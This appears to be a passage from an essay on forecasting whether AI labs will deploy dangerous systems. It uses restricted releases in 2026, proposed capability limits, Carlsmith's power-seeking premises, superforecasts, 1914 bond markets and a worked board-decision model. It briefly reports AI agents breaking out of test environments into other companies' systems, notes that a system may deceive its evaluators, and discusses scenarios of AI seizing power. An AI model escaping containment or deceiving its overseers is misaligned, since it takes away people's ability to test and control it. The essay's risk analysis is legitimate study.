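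Anthropic estimated that open-source models, foreign programmes and other actors outside its control would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Ferguson thought in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have matched it. OpenAI also gave cyber defenders early access. Anthropic kept developing Mythos and had reached version 5.2 by November.

Ferguson sees Glasswing less as a precaution than as a threat to Anthropic's rivals, a way of showing major customers just enough of the model's power. He may be right about the motive, but restraint that also helps a company's business is still restraint, and is probably easier to keep up. A more important limit of Glasswing as an example of restraint is that Anthropic did deploy the model. It restricted who could have a dangerous tool rather than withholding it from everyone, and dozens of organisations put it to real use.

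Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was far better at hacking. The weights became public on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

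Governments have so far mostly asked for reviews. In June President Trump signed an order inviting some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. The White House Accord, the September commitment to audits and internal controls, is also voluntary. It could give a company a reason to hold a system back, but the company would still decide whether to do so.

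On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more demanding proposal, that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. As a measure, they suggested perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

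Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A lab could then make a model much better at acting in the world while its text prediction stayed under the limit.

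This exchange is more promising than a call for everyone to slow down, because the two companies have begun to discuss what they would measure. A joint limit would also address the fear that a rival will go ahead anyway. But neither company had given anything up by early December, and labs would have less confidence in each other if they could get around the limit.

Most of these cases are delays or partial restrictions rather than refusals. The pauses in training and testing after the incidents of 2026 were also delays. The closest case to a refusal was OpenAI's decision to deactivate the research model behind the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI had never meant to release that model.

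Refusal lowers the chance that a system is deployed. Delay usually leaves that chance much the same in the long run, but makes deployment less dangerous if defenders use the time to make repairs. Without repairs, delay achieves very little. The system in the earlier example had an 80% chance of deployment and a 30% chance of then causing a catastrophe, for an overall risk of 24%. If defenders use a delay to cut the 30% to 10%, the overall risk falls to 8%. Refusal would have to cut the chance of deployment from 80% to about 27% to reduce the risk as much.

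A forecast of deployment needs a date. If a lab has a 30% chance of deploying a system in any given year, it probably won't deploy it this year, but the chance that it will within ten years is 97%.

### Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters

Carlsmith devotes a chapter of his report on power-seeking AI to deployment, but he does not estimate its probability separately. Several of his six premises involve the choice to deploy. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

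| Premise, each assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
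| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' figure for the whole argument was 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. One possible reason is that a long chain of premises tends to produce low numbers, because people forget to assume the earlier premises are true when judging later ones, or hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if someone builds AGI by 2070, out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

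They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. They thought strong incentives to build and deploy such systems were even more likely than he did. Their low estimate of the overall risk therefore comes from the later premises, not from a belief that nobody will want to use the systems.

It might still come partly from a belief that people will hold back. The table doesn't show whether it does, because the fourth premise combines deployment with what happens afterwards. Carlsmith's 65% could mean a 90% chance that people deploy unsafe systems and a 72% chance that these then do enormous damage, or those two numbers swapped. The superforecasters' 25% could mean that they trust developers to be careful or society to contain the harm. Someone who wanted to reduce the risk would need separate estimates for deployment and for the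 damage that follows.

Both sets of figures date from before labs had agents that broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and a superforecaster would have much more evidence today. Carlsmith did not move far towards the lower numbers at the time, because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him. He did say that the superforecasters and other outside evidence, such as financial markets not pricing in explosive growth from AI, had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

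### What bond markets expected in July 1914

Investors have a financial reason to predict wars correctly, so their behaviour before 1914 is a useful check on this kind of evidence. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) collects government bond yields from *The Economist*. A yield is the yearly return on a bond at its current price, and it rises when investors sell. The table shows the last yields before the murder of Franz Ferdinand, the yields on the day after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, and the yields on the day before Germany declared war on Russia.

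| Government bonds | 26 June | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

By 24 July, only Austrian yields had moved much. British and Russian yields were exactly where they had been before the assassination. The earlier crises over Morocco and the Balkans had hardly disturbed the London market either. Ferguson (2006) concluded that the war came to investors as "a bolt from the blue".

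A bond price depends on the chance of war multiplied by the damage a war would do, so it combines a behavioural forecast with a mechanism forecast. British bonds had lost 9.3% of their value by the end of 1914. If investors had foreseen that loss on 24 July and thought the chance of war had risen by 30 percentage points, they would have pushed the yield to about 3.43%. The yield stayed at 3.33%. They may have thought a great war unlikely, or expected Britain to stay out, or expected any war to be short and cheap. Ferguson thinks the illusion of a short war was more common among financiers than among soldiers, which suggests that investors' error lay at least partly in the mechanism forecast.

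He also infers that the war was not very probable beforehand, because otherwise more people would have seen it coming. This is less convincing, since well-informed people can fail to see a probable event, especially when four similar crises have just ended peacefully. But it is a useful warning to historians, who know that war came and can easily make each step towards it look inevitable.

*Canary in a Coal Mine* (Hanedar, Göktan and İnce, 2025) studies falling bond prices before the war and suggests that regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans led investors to start expecting major wars. This could be true even if the London market stayed calm in July 1914, since investors can fear a war in the coming years without recognising the crisis that will start it.

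Investors reacted much sooner before the Second World War. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Ferguson tentatively suggests that investors learn mainly from recent wars and that the lesson fades after about 25 years. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe from advanced AI, so calm markets are weak evidence that one is unlikely. Market prices may be better evidence about ordinary economic growth, which investors have plenty of practice predicting.

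### A procedure, with an example

Historical frequencies, expert estimates and market prices all leave a forecaster with the same practical problem of how to judge a particular case. The following steps keep the two forecasts apart:

1. Write down the act, the actor and a date. "This lab will let this system run its research with little supervision before July" is a forecast. "Labs are reckless" is not.
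2. Ask technical experts what would happen if the lab did it, whatever they think of its chances of doing so.
3. Name the people who decide, and anyone who could bring about the deployment without a decision.
4. Estimate *p*, *q*, *D*, *G* and *h* as the deciders see them, with a range for each.
5. Compare the result with how similar actors have behaved.
6. Work out which change in the facts or beliefs would alter the answer.

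The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong, because forecasters tend to use their own opinion of the danger instead of the decision-makers'. Carlsmith lists influences on what decision-makers believe, including how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are and whether the system is deceiving them. He adds that they may expect to profit from an unsafe system for a while before it goes wrong. The inequality counts *G* only when no ruin follows, so it leaves out this profit and somewhat understates the temptation to deploy.

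*G* can also change quickly. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines or win elections for anyone who rewards them but might seize power if they got the chance. People could keep them in a laboratory during a quiet year, but in a pandemic there would be strong pressure to have them design a vaccine. Anyone who forecasts that a lab will hold back should therefore state which emergencies they assume will not happen.

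Suppose a lab's board must decide by July whether to let a finished system run its research. A forecaster sets *G* at 10 and can narrow the board's other beliefs only to the values in the table. The forecaster estimates *q* indirectly, by judging how much of *p* would remain, mostly because of rivals, if the lab held back.

With middling values of *p* = 5%, half the risk remaining, *D* = 300 and *h* = 0, the board avoids an expected loss from ruin of (0.05 − 0.025) × 300, or 7.5, by holding back. It gives up 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, so it deploys. For each value, the last column shows how often the board holds back if all 54 possible combinations of values are equally likely.

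| The board's beliefs | Values | Holds back in |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ruin if it deploys (*p*) | 2%, 5%, 10% | 17%, 28%, 50% |
| Share of that risk remaining if it holds back (*q*/*p*) | 20%, 50%, 90% | 50%, 39%, 6% |
| Loss from ruin (*D*) | 100, 300, 1,000 | 0%, 28%, 67% |
| Value of holding back (*h*) | 0, −5 | 37%, 26% |

The board holds back in 17 of the 54 combinations and deploys in 37, or 69%. If there is also a 10% chance that the system gets into real use after the board says no, through a leak or a series of small permissions, the chance of deployment rises to about 72%.

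Suppose the technical experts think deployment has a 5% to 20% chance of causing ruin, which is higher than the board's own range. The board's estimate affects whether it deploys, but if the experts are right, the overall risk is the chance of deployment multiplied by their estimate, which comes to between 3.6% and 14%.

That range is too wide, because a board is more likely to notice a greater danger. If the board estimates the danger at 10% when it is really 20%, it deploys in half the combinations. The chance of deployment is then 55% with the accidental route included, and multiplying that by the 20% danger gives an overall risk of 11%. If the board estimates 2% when the danger is really 5%, the chance of deployment is 85% and the overall risk is about 4%. The range is therefore about 4% to 11%, and the more dangerous system carries more overall risk even though it is less likely to be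 deployed.

The equal weights are arbitrary, and a forecaster who had talked to the board could choose better ones. The table is still useful for comparing ways to encourage restraint. Outsiders may find it hard to change how much the board minds ruin, but a reliable agreement among rivals could reduce the share of the risk that remains when the lab holds back. If that share fell from 90% to 20%, the board would hold back in 50% of combinations instead of 6%. On these numbers, better tests would help less, and only if they revealed a danger the board had missed.

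The result is harder to compare with the record for AI than for war. The cases from 2026 include several delays and hardly any refusals, which is consistent with a high chance of eventual deployment. But developers thought few of those systems were likely to bring ruin. The pre-1914 crises are closer in that respect, and they suggest that leaders hold back more often than not. However, several of those leaders held back because they were too weak to fight, which may not be true of a leading lab.

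Publishing a forecast can also change what people do. Bloch campaigned in the hope that forecasting ruin would help prevent it. But the speaker in the Carnegie Council's *Was World War I Inevitable?* warns that people who think something is inevitable do not try to prevent it. In the example, the experts' 20% estimate might raise the board's *p* and persuade it to wait. A forecast that a rival will almost certainly deploy would raise *q* and make waiting seem pointless, even if the forecaster meant it as a warning.

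This makes failed forecasts hard to judge. In 2008 Ferguson quoted the physicist Richard Garwin, who put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If the chance had stayed at 20% every year, there would have been less than a 2% chance of reaching 2026 without an explosion. Garwin may have been too pessimistic, or warnings like his may have led governments to guard nuclear material more carefully. A forecaster can reduce this ambiguity by stating the conditions in advance, for example a 70% chance that the lab deploys by July if its rivals make no agreement and the board learns nothing new about the danger. If the rivals then reach an agreement and the lab waits, the forecast hasn't failed, because its conditions weren't met.
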